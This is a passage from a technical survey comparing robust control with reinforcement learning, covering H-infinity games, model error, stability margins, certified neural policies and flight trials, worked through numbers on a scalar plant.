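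If the worst case does occur, the regret is zero, because at the saddle point even a clairvoyant has no better reply. Start the scalar plant at x = 1 with the game controller for γ = 1.44. Its regret is zero under the pushes −0.88, −0.32 and so on, 0.68 if there are no pushes, and 2.7 if the same pushes come with the opposite sign. LQR has a regret of zero in the calm case and 0.74 under the game controller's worst case. (The linear term in the bound is slack. Regret is a quadratic function of the disturbance that never goes below zero and equals zero at w*, so it can only grow with the square of the gap.)

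Karapetyan and colleagues compare this with an optimistic controller, which acts as if a forecast of the disturbance were correct. If the forecast error is as large as the gap between w and w*, the optimistic controller has the smaller regret bound. But a smaller bound doesn't guarantee smaller regret, and the result depends heavily on the two errors being equal. A gust forecast might be far more accurate than a worst-case assumption, or there might be no forecast at all.

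They also cite several designs that minimise worst-case regret instead of worst-case cost, so that damage no foresight could have prevented doesn't count. How much difference this makes depends on the plant. On the scalar plant, a controller that knows a long, steady push is coming can keep the cost down to 0.007 per unit of disturbance energy, whereas one without foresight can't guarantee less than 0.83. Regret is therefore nearly the same as cost, and the fixed gain with the lowest worst-case regret is −5.996, compared with −6 for the one with the lowest norm.

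### When the model is good enough to trust

The simplest alternative is certainty equivalence, in which the engineer fits a model to data and computes the LQR controller as if the model were exact. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves that the extra LQR cost scales with the square of the model error once the error is small enough. An earlier robust design by Dean and colleagues had a guarantee that scales with the error itself. Reducing the model error tenfold therefore improves the certainty-equivalence bound a hundredfold and the robust bound tenfold.

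However, Mania and colleagues stress that certainty equivalence needs a much smaller error than the robust design before it can guarantee stability. The scalar plant shows both effects. Suppose the true growth factor is 2.7, but the estimate from the data is wrong. The table lists the average cost of two controllers computed from the wrong model and run on the true plant.

| Growth factor in the model | LQR | Game at the lowest γ |
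|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | unstable | 35.6 |
| 2.2 | 125 | 33.2 |
| 2.5 | 35.1 | 33.2 |
| 2.7 | 32.2 | 37.0 |
| 3.2 | 44.0 | 68.8 |

For small errors, the added cost follows the quadratic law. A model with a factor of 2.8 adds 0.50 to the cost of LQR, and one with a factor of 2.75 adds 0.13. If the model greatly underestimates the growth, LQR fails, while the cautious controller is hardly affected. But if the model overestimates the growth, both controllers push too hard, and the cautious one does worse.

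### Random plants instead of an adversary

The designer can treat model error as random, a middle course between ignoring it and assuming the worst. Gravell, Mohajerin Esfahani and Summers argue in *Robust Control Design for Linear Systems via Multiplicative Noise* that the sets of possible plants used in robust control are hard to relate to data, because the errors that come from data are statistical. They let the plant's coefficients vary randomly at every step, with variances that the engineer can estimate from trajectories, and solve a modified Riccati equation.

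For the scalar plant, designing for a growth factor with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives K = −5.40 and raises the cost on the nominal plant by 1 per cent. The real error is constant, however, and a controller designed for random variations might not tolerate it, because random variations push the state inwards about as often as outwards, which could help to stabilise it. Gravell and colleagues prove that the controller does tolerate constant errors up to a certain size. Their formula for a one-state system guarantees a tolerance of 0.30 here, although the loop actually tolerates 0.73.

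Domain randomisation, which trained the policies with random masses in the previous comparisons, draws a plant at random for each run and keeps it fixed. The designer minimises the average cost over the draws. If the growth factor is equally likely to be 2.4, 2.7 or 3.0, the best gain is −5.44, slightly less cautious than the game at γ = 1.44. If it is equally likely to be 2.2, 2.7 or 3.2, the best gain is −5.70, and the extra cost on the nominal plant is 6 per cent. Widening the range therefore makes the controller more cautious, as lowering γ does. The range has a similar limit, since no fixed gain stabilises two plants whose growth factors differ by 2 or more.

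A range of masses is easier to explain to a colleague than an attenuation level, but it covers only the parameters the designer thought to vary. In the experiments described earlier, training with random masses did better than RARL on most of Zhai and colleagues' tasks, but training with random parameters did worse than adversarial training on Lutter and colleagues' physical pendulums.

### An adversary tied to recorded data

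*Distributional Robustness in Minimax Linear Quadratic Control with Wasserstein Distance* (Kim and Yang, 2021) keeps the adversary but makes it start from recorded disturbances. The adversary chooses a probability distribution for w, with a penalty of λ times the squared Wasserstein distance from the recorded distribution. That squared distance is the smallest mean squared displacement that turns one distribution into the other. The worst distribution is the recorded one with every sample moved. On the scalar plant at λ = 2.0736, the adversary replaces each recorded w with 1.58w − 0.88x.

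The resulting Riccati equation is the one from the H-infinity game with λ in place of γ². At λ = 2.0736 the gain is therefore −5.4957 again, whatever the data. The data affect the controller only by adding a constant input to counter the average disturbance. *Minimax Control of Ambiguous Linear Stochastic Systems Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Kim and Yang, 2020) presented an earlier version with a zero average, in which the controller does not depend on the data at all once λ is fixed.

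The data can help to set λ. For every distribution within a distance θ of the record, the cost is at most λθ² plus the value of the game, and the engineer can pick the λ that makes this bound smallest. On the scalar plant, with samples of variance 1 and θ² = 0.39, this again gives λ = 2.07. If θ is large enough that the true distribution lies within θ of the record with a given probability, the bound holds on new data with at least that probability. This is more useful than a guarantee against everything, and a longer record permits a smaller θ. But the bound covers only the distribution of the disturbance and assumes the plant is known, so errors in the plant model still need the H-infinity argument.

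### The same setting in deep reinforcement learning

Designers of neural policies rarely have an equation that links the adversary's strength to a guarantee. In the methods described earlier, they fix a force cap, vary the strength at random during training, or let the program adjust γ. They can also train at several strengths and keep the policy that tests best, but the choice then depends on the test. Among the five designs in this section's first table, LQR would test best on the nominal plant, while the design with the lowest γ would test best on a plant with a growth factor of 3.2.

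Training also limits the adversary's strength, and this limit can be tighter than the one in the game. Suppose a run on the scalar plant starts from rest and ends when the state passes 1, and the reward is the number of steps survived. A capped adversary that always pushes one way with a force of 5 moves the state to 0.75 in the first step. Every controller with a gain between −4.6 and −5.25 then fails at the second step. The return is the same throughout that range, so the program has no gradient to follow, even though any gain from about −5.44 to −6 would survive indefinitely.

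At a force of 3, runs last four steps with K = −4.6, five with −4.7 and seven with −4.75, and the controller survives once K reaches −4.78, so small improvements do show up in the return. A schedule that starts with a weak adversary and strengthens it in small steps keeps training in this region. Lutter and colleagues' method failed when it trained only on the states it visited, which looks like the same problem because the failure disappeared with weaker adversaries.

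### Limits that no setting removes

Poor performance under disturbance can also come from the task itself. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021) studied this in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, using a simulated pole balancing on a cart, where the controller observes only one point on the pole. Balancing is harder when that point is lower, because the camera then mostly shows where the cart is and little about the pole's tilt.

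Control theory turns this into a bound. Let p be the factor by which the pole's fall grows at each time step. When the visible point is below the top, there is also a motion of cart and pole that grows by a factor q at each step while the visible point stays still. For any stabilising linear controller, the peak amplification from sensor noise to the position of the visible point is at least

|pq − 1| / |p − q|.

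As the visible point moves down, q approaches p and the bound goes to infinity. With the simulator's masses, its 1-metre pole and 50 steps per second, the bound is 2.1 for a point at 0.9 metres, 2.9 at 0.8 and 3.9 at 0.7. Related bounds cover nonlinear controllers, provided the pole stays nearly upright, and no choice of γ or amount of training can get below these bounds.

Xu and colleagues tested both model-free reinforcement learning and a method that fitted a linear model to recorded trajectories and computed an H-infinity controller from it. Both methods received the point's position, either directly or from a neural network that estimated it from camera images. The network's errors were 0.03 per cent of the range for depth images and 0.25 per cent for colour images. As more of the pole was hidden, both methods needed more data and ended up performing worse, and sensor noise did more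 harm.

The experiment gives a designer a reason to calculate the bound before adjusting the adversary. If a robot fails because its camera points at the wrong part of the pole, a stronger adversary will only make training slower. But the experiment varied just one task in a simulator, so it doesn't show that such bounds predict the difficulty of learning in general.

### Does caution transfer to new tasks?

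So far this section has considered the performance lost to caution on a single task. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) study whether a program that has learned to behave cautiously on some tasks will do so on others. In their theory, a task is a matrix Q of state weights. The ordinary controller for the task is LQR, and the safe controller has the best possible worst-case performance against disturbances of limited energy. They compare how steeply each controller changes with Q, measured by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of the change in the controller to the change in Q. A steeper mapping from task to controller is generally harder to learn from examples.

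Their theorem states that the Lipschitz constant of the safe mapping is at least

α³ / (‖A‖(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖))

times that of the ordinary one, where A and B are the plant's matrices, R weights control effort, and α, at most 1, measures how far the extremes of the three matrices coincide. The factor can be arbitrarily large, but it can also be below 1, in which case the theorem doesn't establish that the safe mapping is steeper. The plant must be strongly stable without control. If B and R are 1, for example, ‖A‖ must be below 0.26, and even with α = 1 the factor exceeds 1 only when ‖A‖ is below 0.17. The matrices must also be symmetric and commute with one another. The scalar plant, with its growth factor of 2.7, is far outside these conditions.

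The one-state plant x⁺ = 0.1x + u + w shows where the steepness comes from. Control effort has a weight of 1, and the state has a weight q between 0 and 1. As q increases, the LQR gain rises smoothly from 0 to 0.05, with a maximum slope of 0.10. The safe gain rises with a slope of 1.11 until q reaches 0.09, then stays at 0.1. Its maximum slope is eleven times that of the LQR gain, but it is constant over 91 per cent of the tasks, which makes it very easy to learn there.

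The steep part also depends on finding the lowest possible norm separately for each q. If the designer fixes one γ for all tasks, at any value above about 1.005, the steepest slope is again 0.10, the same as for LQR. In one dimension, at least, the difficulty comes from minimizing the norm for every task. Whether this holds for larger plants is an open question, but probably easy to test.

Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that the Lipschitz constant is a stand-in for generalisation. They support the theory with experiments in which a student program imitates a safe or an unsafe teacher. The table shows the average distance between student and teacher.

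| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear plant, finite data | safe | 2.2 | 4018 |
| Linear plant, finite data | unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter, disturbance forces | safe | 0.7 | 194 |
| Quadcopter | unsafe | 0.3 | 25 |
| Language model, customer records | safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Language model, customer records | unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The pattern is consistent, and the differences are large in the first two settings. However, the errors measure how far the student was from the teacher, not how often the student did something dangerous. The language-model result may also have a simpler explanation. The teacher, GPT-5.2, had the safety requirements in its prompt, while the student, a small Llama model, received only the task, the browser pages and its own past commands. The student had to infer the rules from examples, which would be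 harder on new tasks even if the mapping from task to safe behaviour were not steep.

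## Checking the margins of the finished controller

An engineer needs only the controller and a model of the plant to check the margins, so the check works equally well for LQR, an H-infinity design or a linear policy learned from data. H-infinity designs need the check too, because their norm covers only the disturbance and the error signal that the engineer chose at the start.

### Gain and phase errors together

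A typical requirement is a gain margin of 6 decibels and a phase margin of 45 degrees. This gain margin means the loop stays stable while the actuator delivers anything from half to twice the commanded input. In *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020) warn that a loop with large gain and phase margins can still be fragile, because real plants differ from their models in gain and phase at the same time.

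The extreme example from Seiler and colleagues is a loop that tolerates any gain between 0.2 and 2.1 and any phase shift below 45 degrees. Evaluating their formula for the loop response L shows that L passes within 0.12 of the critical point −1, at about 2.3 radians per unit of time. A gain 10 per cent too high, combined with a lag of 5 degrees, therefore brings the loop to the edge of instability. They explain that this was seldom a problem when engineers designed simple controllers with graphs. A computer searching over a rich class of controllers, as in reinforcement learning, can improve both classical margins while making the loop less tolerant of gain and phase errors that occur together.

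The disk margin measures both errors at once. Multiply L by a complex number

f = (1 + δ/2) / (1 − δ/2), with |δ| < α.

The size of f is a gain error and its angle is a phase error. For a given α, the possible values of f fill a disk that crosses the real axis at (2 − α)/(2 + α) and (2 + α)/(2 − α). The loop reaches the edge of instability when 1 + fL = 0, which rearranges to δ = 2(1 + L)/(1 − L). The disk margin is the smallest size of δ over all frequencies. In the example it is about 0.13, which covers gain errors of 13 or 14 per cent and phase errors of 7 degrees.

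The required margin depends on frequency. Seiler and colleagues plot the measured responses of many hard disk drives against one simple design model. The model is accurate up to 2 or 3 radians per second (on a rescaled axis), but above that the drives differ from it in both gain and phase. A phase margin of 45 degrees might be enough for a controller that acts only below that frequency, but not for a faster one.

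### What the scalar controllers tolerate

If the actuator delivers m times the commanded input, each step multiplies the scalar plant's state by 2.7 + 0.45mK. The loop is stable when this factor lies between −1 and 1.

| Controller | Actuator gain tolerated | Gain range the norm guarantees | Gain range of the disk | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | 0.73 to 1.58 | 0.73 to 1.27 | 0.73 to 1.38 | 21.4° |
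| Game at γ = 1.44 | 0.69 to 1.50 | 0.69 to 1.31 | 0.69 to 1.45 | 21.7° |
| Game at the lowest γ | 0.63 to 1.37 | 0.63 to 1.37 | 0.73 to 1.37 | 21.3° |

The controller with the lowest norm tolerates the weakest actuator but has the least room for one that is too strong. It already cancels the whole state at each step, so any extra force pushes the state past zero. LQR pushes less hard and can absorb an increase of 58 per cent. (The continuous-time LQR guarantee, with no upper limit on gain, does not apply here because the controller holds its input constant for a whole step.)

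An actuator error has the same effect as a disturbance w = 3(m − 1)u, so the small-gain theorem guarantees stability while |m − 1| is below 1 divided by three times the H-infinity norm. Lowering the norm therefore widens the guaranteed range, here from 27 to 37 per cent in each direction. But LQR also tolerates gain increases beyond its guaranteed range, and lowering the norm removed that extra margin. LQR is therefore the better choice when motors tend to be stronger than their data sheets state, even though it has the worst norm of the three controllers.

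The controllers rank differently again by disk margin, which is largest for the middle one. The fixed gain with the largest disk margin is K = −5.57, which tolerates an increase or decrease by a factor of 1.48.

None of these controllers comes close to meeting the usual requirement. For any fixed gain on this plant, the highest tolerable actuator gain is 2.18 times the lowest, whereas a 6-decibel margin in both directions needs a ratio of 4. The phase margin cannot exceed 21.7 degrees. The plant and its timing set these limits, so changing γ cannot remove them. If the controller acted twice as often, it could just meet the gain requirement, but the phase margin would still be at most about 37 degrees.

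### Several channels and nonlinear parts

With several actuators, testing one at a time can be badly misleading. Suppose a closed loop with two states and two actuators, whose gains m₁ and m₂ should both be 1, follows

dx₁/dt = −m₁x₁ − 10(m₁ − 1)x₂

dx₂/dt = 10(m₂ − 1)x₁ − m₂x₂

If either gain, m₁ or m₂, is exactly 1, the loop is stable for every positive value of the other, but it is unstable at m₁ = 1.1 and m₂ = 0.9. Seiler and colleagues extend disk margins to simultaneous errors in several channels, a simple case of structured singular value analysis.

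For a finished controller, that analysis computes an upper bound on μ at each of many frequencies. If the highest bound is 0.8, the loop tolerates every error of the permitted structure up to 1.25 times the assumed size. In the two-actuator loop, μ at zero frequency is about 10, which matches the failure when both gains are wrong by a tenth. The engineer has to space the frequencies closely, because the analysis can miss a narrow peak between two of them.

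Saturating motors and neural networks are nonlinear, so they need another tool. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) is an inequality, integrated over time, that a component's input v and output w always satisfy. For the hyperbolic tangent, a common building block of neural networks, one such constraint is

∫ w(v − w) dt ≥ 0,

since the output always has the same sign as the input and is never larger. The engineer replaces the component with this inequality. If everything else in the loop is linear, a convex search can then look for a proof that the loop is stable with any component that satisfies it.

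Knowing more about a nonlinear component of the controller can considerably widen the range over which stability is guaranteed. Suppose the controller for γ = 1.44 on the scalar plant is u = 5.4957x + q tanh(x), where q is a weight that a program might learn. If we know only that tanh(x) is no larger in magnitude than x, we can guarantee stability for q between −1.72 and 1.72. If we also know that it has the same sign as x, the upper limit rises to 2.73. The guarantee is somewhat conservative, because the proof must cover every component that satisfies the inequality, including some that behave quite unlike a hyperbolic tangent.

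### From the calculation to flight

All these margins depend on the model, so engineers then test the controller in simulations and trials. The best-known trial of an H-infinity controller took place on a Harrier, a jet that can hover on engine thrust as well as fly on its wings. *Flight Control Systems* describes a "huge gap" between the elegant theory and a control law an aircraft could use. The controllers had many internal states, and it was unclear how to adjust them as flight conditions changed.

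Work at Cambridge narrowed the gap in stages, beginning with a control law for a generic model of such an aircraft. In *Taking H∞ control into flight*, Hyde and Glover (1993) then reported piloted simulations of a law for the Harrier's longitudinal motion. They used loop shaping, in which the engineer first chooses weights that give the loop high gain at some frequencies and low gain at others. The H-infinity step then makes the shaped loop as robust as possible to a type of model error closely related to the gap metric. They also dealt with actuators that reach their limits. In *Review of Multivariable Control Applied to the VAAC Harrier*, Hyde recalls that the group first adjusted to flight conditions by switching between controllers, and that they learned how to select weights by working on the aircraft. Each controller's margins at its own flight condition do not measure robustness at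 the moment of switching, which is one reason simulations and flights were necessary.

Hyde, Glover and Shanks (1995), in *VSTOL first flight on an H-infinity control law*, report that the flights succeeded. They conclude that the method is practical for plants with several inputs and outputs, and that it could shorten design time and improve robustness.

An H-infinity controller did less well in a later set of flights. Seiler (2018), in *Enhancing Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a small flexible aircraft that suffers from flutter, a growing oscillation in which wing bending and the aircraft's motion reinforce each other. The team flew an H-infinity controller, a classical one and a third design, and all three added damping at the design speed of 23 metres per second. The classical controller and the third design also flew safely above the speed at which the uncontrolled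 aircraft flutters, but the H-infinity controller did not raise the flutter speed. Seiler attributes this to the design objective and the test plan, and in preliminary simulations of redesigned controllers, H-infinity did slightly better than the others. He also proposes defining the safe operating range of airspeeds as those at which every input and output keeps a gain margin of 6 decibels and a phase margin of 45 degrees.

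### A trained controller without margins

Reinforcement learning inherits the weakness of the cost it minimises. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) showed this in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using Doyle's 1978 counterexample converted to 0.1-second time steps. Their policy was a linear controller with two internal states and four adjustable parameters. They took 100 gradient steps from each of 30,000 random settings and kept the best result. To save time, they computed the expected rewards exactly instead of estimating them from simulated runs.

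| | Optimal LQG controller | Best trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 137,300 | 148,800 |
| Actuator gain tolerated | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 |
| Phase margin | 0.070° | 0.331° |
| Disk margin, as a gain factor | 1.0007 | 1.009 |

The trained policy is slightly more robust because the search stopped at a cost about 8 per cent above the minimum. A search that got closer to the minimum would probably have produced a more fragile controller.

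Doyle had already found that a heavier penalty on state errors or more process noise only shrinks the margins further. The reason, according to Seiler's slides, is that "process noise is not model uncertainty." The noise enters from outside the loop, whereas a wrong actuator gain changes the loop itself.

Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied the control input by 1 + δ during training, with δ drawn at random between −b and b. They tried values of b from 0 to 0.4, with 20 training runs for each. Both the disk margin and the cost rose with b, so a designer can trade performance for robustness by choosing b. One would expect this, because the undiscounted average cost stays finite only if the policy stabilises the plant at practically every gain in the range. Their method requires no model, though they used one afterwards to calculate the margins.

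The second example is a simplified flexible aircraft with four states, for which the optimal LQG controller has a disk margin of only 1.0091. Twenty-five trials with a smaller controller that could not reproduce the LQG solution ended with costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085, against an optimum of 0.0072. The disk margins of the resulting policies ranged from 1.0131 to 1.31. Policies with nearly the same reward can therefore tolerate gain errors of about 1 per cent or about 30 per cent, and telling them apart requires checking the margin.

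### Dynamics that training does not reveal

Random gain errors do not represent dynamics that the model omits. Suppose the scalar plant's actuator moves only part of the way to a new command in each step. If it moves less than 63 per cent of the way, the loop is unstable for every fixed gain K, so all three controllers in the earlier table fail at the same point. Only a controller that accounts for the actuator's state could tolerate a slower actuator.

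Svedlund and Lennartson (2025), in *Robust Linear Quadratic Reinforcement Learning*, examined the same kind of omission in a DC motor. Their model-free method learned a controller from the motor's angle and speed, but the actual system also had a resonance or an extra lag. Both the learning and the stability of the loop were surprisingly sensitive to these missing dynamics. Low-pass filtering the control and state signals greatly reduced the problem. A model-based method, which first fitted a second-order model to the data, worked well without the filter and needed much less data. The filtered model-free method sometimes performed slightly better, but Svedlund and Lennartson recommend the model-based method overall, partly because an engineer can check the fitted model separately.

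A more serious failure is a controller that achieves a low training cost but leaves the loop unstable. Sznaier and Bozdag (2025), in *Challenges in Model Agnostic Controller Learning for Unstable Systems*, optimised a controller to follow a pulse, using a plant with one state that grows by a factor of 1.1 per step. The resulting cost was 9 per cent below the best that any linear controller can achieve while keeping the whole loop stable. The controller achieved this by mathematically cancelling the plant's unstable motion, so it never responds to that motion. A single push of 0.001 on the control input then grows into an error of more than 1 within about 100 steps. The training task included no such push, so the cost did not reveal the instability. A small neural network trained on the same task failed in the same way, and Sznaier and Bozdag prove that any continuous controller with finite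 memory that reaches this cost must also fail this way.

Adding a little random noise to the control input during training exposed the problem and led to a stable controller, though performance fell by 25 per cent. With the noise on the reference signal instead, training still produced the unstable cancellation. Sznaier and Bozdag cite Venkataraman and Seiler's training as earlier evidence for noise at the input, but that method multiplied the input by a random gain. This would not help in the pulse task, since the cancellation is exact at any gain. It worked in Doyle's example because process noise was already exciting every motion of the plant.

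They also tried learning a stabilising controller first and then training a second one around it. This came close to the best achievable performance, but the guarantee applies only to plants that do not initially respond in the wrong direction. For the general case, they suggest learning a model whose error is measured by the gap metric. This currently requires the plant's frequency response, and they call for a version that works with ordinary recorded data.

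### The driver and the engineer

In *The driver and the engineer*, Bernat, Chen and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning and robust control do complementary jobs, roughly like the driver and the engineer of a racing team. Reinforcement learning may well be the driver, but somebody still has to design the car and diagnose its faults. They think robust control has perhaps already had more impact by identifying the limits of what a plant allows, which guide the choice of sensors and actuators, than through its controllers.

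The toy plant has two states, both driven by the same input. Without input, one grows by a factor of 1 + α per step and the other stays constant. At α = 0 the input moves both states equally, so no controller can influence the difference between them, and random noise makes that difference drift without limit. At large α the plant is very unstable. The experiments compared α = 0.02, 0.6 and 8. The best possible cost at 0.02 and at 8 is about ten times that at 0.6.

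A model-free policy gradient method came close to the best possible cost in all three cases. At the extremes, though, even the best possible cost was poor, and a user who saw only the score might blame the algorithm rather than the plant. A fitted model can show the user that the input barely controls one direction, but it can also be misleading. With little data at α = 0.02, the controllers with the lowest predicted costs were often the worst on the real plant, and many were unstable. The experiment is deliberately tiny, so it is more an illustration of the division of labour than a measurement of it. The camera experiment of Xu and colleagues, described earlier, illustrates the same point on a harder task.

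### Policies that come with a proof

Some researchers build the check into the learning. *Robust reinforcement learning control* (Kretchmar, Young and colleagues, 2001) replaces the nonlinear and changing parts of a neural network with uncertainties, so that robust control theory can prove the loop stable while the network is learning. The network runs in parallel with an ordinary controller. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability* (Anderson, Young and colleagues) lists two integral quadratic constraints, one for the hyperbolic tangents and one for the weights as they change.

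Changing weights need not be dangerous. In the earlier example, x² falls at every step as long as the weight q stays between −1.72 and 2.73, no matter how fast learning changes it. The proof requires a linear model of the plant and covers all weight changes within the stated limits. The 2001 demonstration used a simple control task, and Kretchmar (2000) applied the method to several tasks in his dissertation. Anderson, Young and colleagues (2007) studied networks with internal memory in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Control Using Integral Quadratic Constraints for Recurrent Neural Networks*.

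A theorem guarantees that under the weighted average of Cheng and colleagues, introduced earlier, the state enters a region around rest and stays there. The region grows with the linear model's error and with the network's weight in the average times the largest difference between the network's output and the H-infinity controller's. On the scalar plant with K = −6, a weight of 0.2 and a difference of at most 10 keep the state within 0.45 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.9 of rest. The theorem does not restrict how the network acts inside that region, so it does not guarantee that the state comes to rest.

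Cheng and colleagues tested this on a simulated cartpole, which has four states, using an H-infinity controller designed from a model whose mass and length were wrong by about 60 per cent. The average performed best when the network had a weight of about one fifth. As the theorem predicts, the largest deviations shrank when the designed controller had more weight. They also tested the average on a car-following task and a racing simulator with 29 sensors, but the designed controllers there were not H-infinity controllers, so the theorem does not cover the largest systems they tried. The region is also meaningful only if the engineer supplies bounds on the model error and the difference in outputs.

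*Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (Donti, Roderick and colleagues, 2020) instead corrects each output of the network. A final layer solves a small convex problem that moves the output to the nearest action meeting a robust stability condition. For the scalar plant at x = 1, with a model error of up to 0.3 and the next state required to be at most 0.95, the permitted inputs run from 4.56 to 7.44. The layer therefore leaves an output of 5 unchanged and raises an output of 3 to 4.56. Because the network trains with this layer in place, it can learn to choose well among the permitted inputs.

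This method needs the same kind of model and disturbance bound as robust control, and its guarantee covers the same worst-case disturbances but none outside the assumed set. Donti and colleagues report that, in several domains, it performed better on average than robust control methods and was more stable in the worst case than ordinary deep reinforcement learning.

*Youla-REN* (Wang and Manchester, 2021) uses a class of networks that all keep the loop stable, so a standard learning algorithm can change the parameters freely. The idea goes back to Youla's description of all stabilising controllers. A stabilising controller runs alongside a model that predicts the next measurement, and the network's only input is the prediction error. On the scalar plant with K = −6 and an extra input v from the network, the next state is −0.45v − 0.15w. Subtracting the prediction, −0.45v, leaves −0.15w, which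 does not depend on v. The network's output therefore never affects its own input, and any stable network keeps the loop stable.

When the model is wrong, some of that feedback returns. If the real growth factor is 2.8 instead of 2.7, the prediction error includes 0.1x, and the small-gain theorem guarantees stability only for networks with a gain below 20. At a growth factor of 3.0, the limit is about 5. Wang and Manchester use networks whose stability and gain the designer can fix in advance. They guarantee that any two trajectories under the same inputs converge exponentially, and they demonstrated this in simulation. *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System* (2021) covers linear plants whose state the controller cannot fully measure, and *React to Surprises* (2025) continues the work on feedback controllers that are stable by design.

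### A guarantee from data alone

All the methods so far need some model of the plant. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to do without one in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*. They train a neural network to represent an energy-like function that is zero at rest and positive elsewhere. Their theorem applies when the average change in this function along recorded runs, plus a small multiple of the squared state, is sufficiently negative. It then gives a lower bound on the probability that the plant is mean-square stable, meaning that the expected squared state goes to zero. The bound rises with the number and length of the runs. The theorem also assumes that the distribution of states settles at a certain rate, which would be hard to check without a model.

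A more basic problem is that the theorem's condition, as stated, can never be met, however much data the user collects. Let E be the largest value the energy function can take. Over a run of T steps the function can fall by at most E, so the average fall per step is at most E/T. To account for the finite length of the runs, the theorem requires an average fall greater than an allowance of at least 2E/T^(1−p), where p lies between 0 and 1. This allowance is always larger than E/T. With the paper's settings of 250 steps and an upper limit of 1,000 on the squared state, the allowance is at least three times the largest possible average fall if E has its smallest possible value of 10.

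The learning algorithm may still be useful. On a simulated cartpole, with 20 runs of 250 steps per update, it brought the cart and pole to rest from several starting points, while the standard algorithm REINFORCE left the pole oscillating and the cart away from its target. But these tests don't certify the controller, which would require a different theorem.

### Certificates and tests bound the margin from opposite sides

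*Robust Zero-Sum Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) frames training as a game against an adversary and proposes measuring a trained policy's sensitivity before using it on a real machine. If an attack makes the controller fail, the margin is no larger than the disturbance used, while a certificate shows that the margin is at least as large as the errors it covers. For the scalar LQR controller, the norm certifies actuator gains up to 1.27, and a failed test at 1.7 shows that the limit is no higher than that. The true limit is 1.58. An engineer can raise the lower bound with a sharper proof or reduce the upper bound with a better attack.

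Tests near the stability limit are easy to misread because a barely unstable loop diverges slowly. At an actuator gain of 1.6, the state under LQR grows by 4.6 per cent per step. Starting from 0.1, it reaches only 0.24 after 20 steps and takes about 50 to pass 1. A tester who runs 20 steps and counts a failure only when the state passes 1 would wrongly record the gain as safe. The ball and kick trials on four-legged robots give no lower bound on a margin either.

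If an engineer linearises a neural policy around its resting point and calculates a disk margin, the result holds only for small motions, and a hard push may take the robot well outside them. Seiler and colleagues suggest combining the disk margin with simulation testing. The margin calculation also produces the smallest gain and phase error that destabilises the linear loop, as a system that the engineer can insert into a detailed nonlinear simulation. The engineer can then start testing from the error that theory predicts is most dangerous, instead of relying on a trained adversary to find it.
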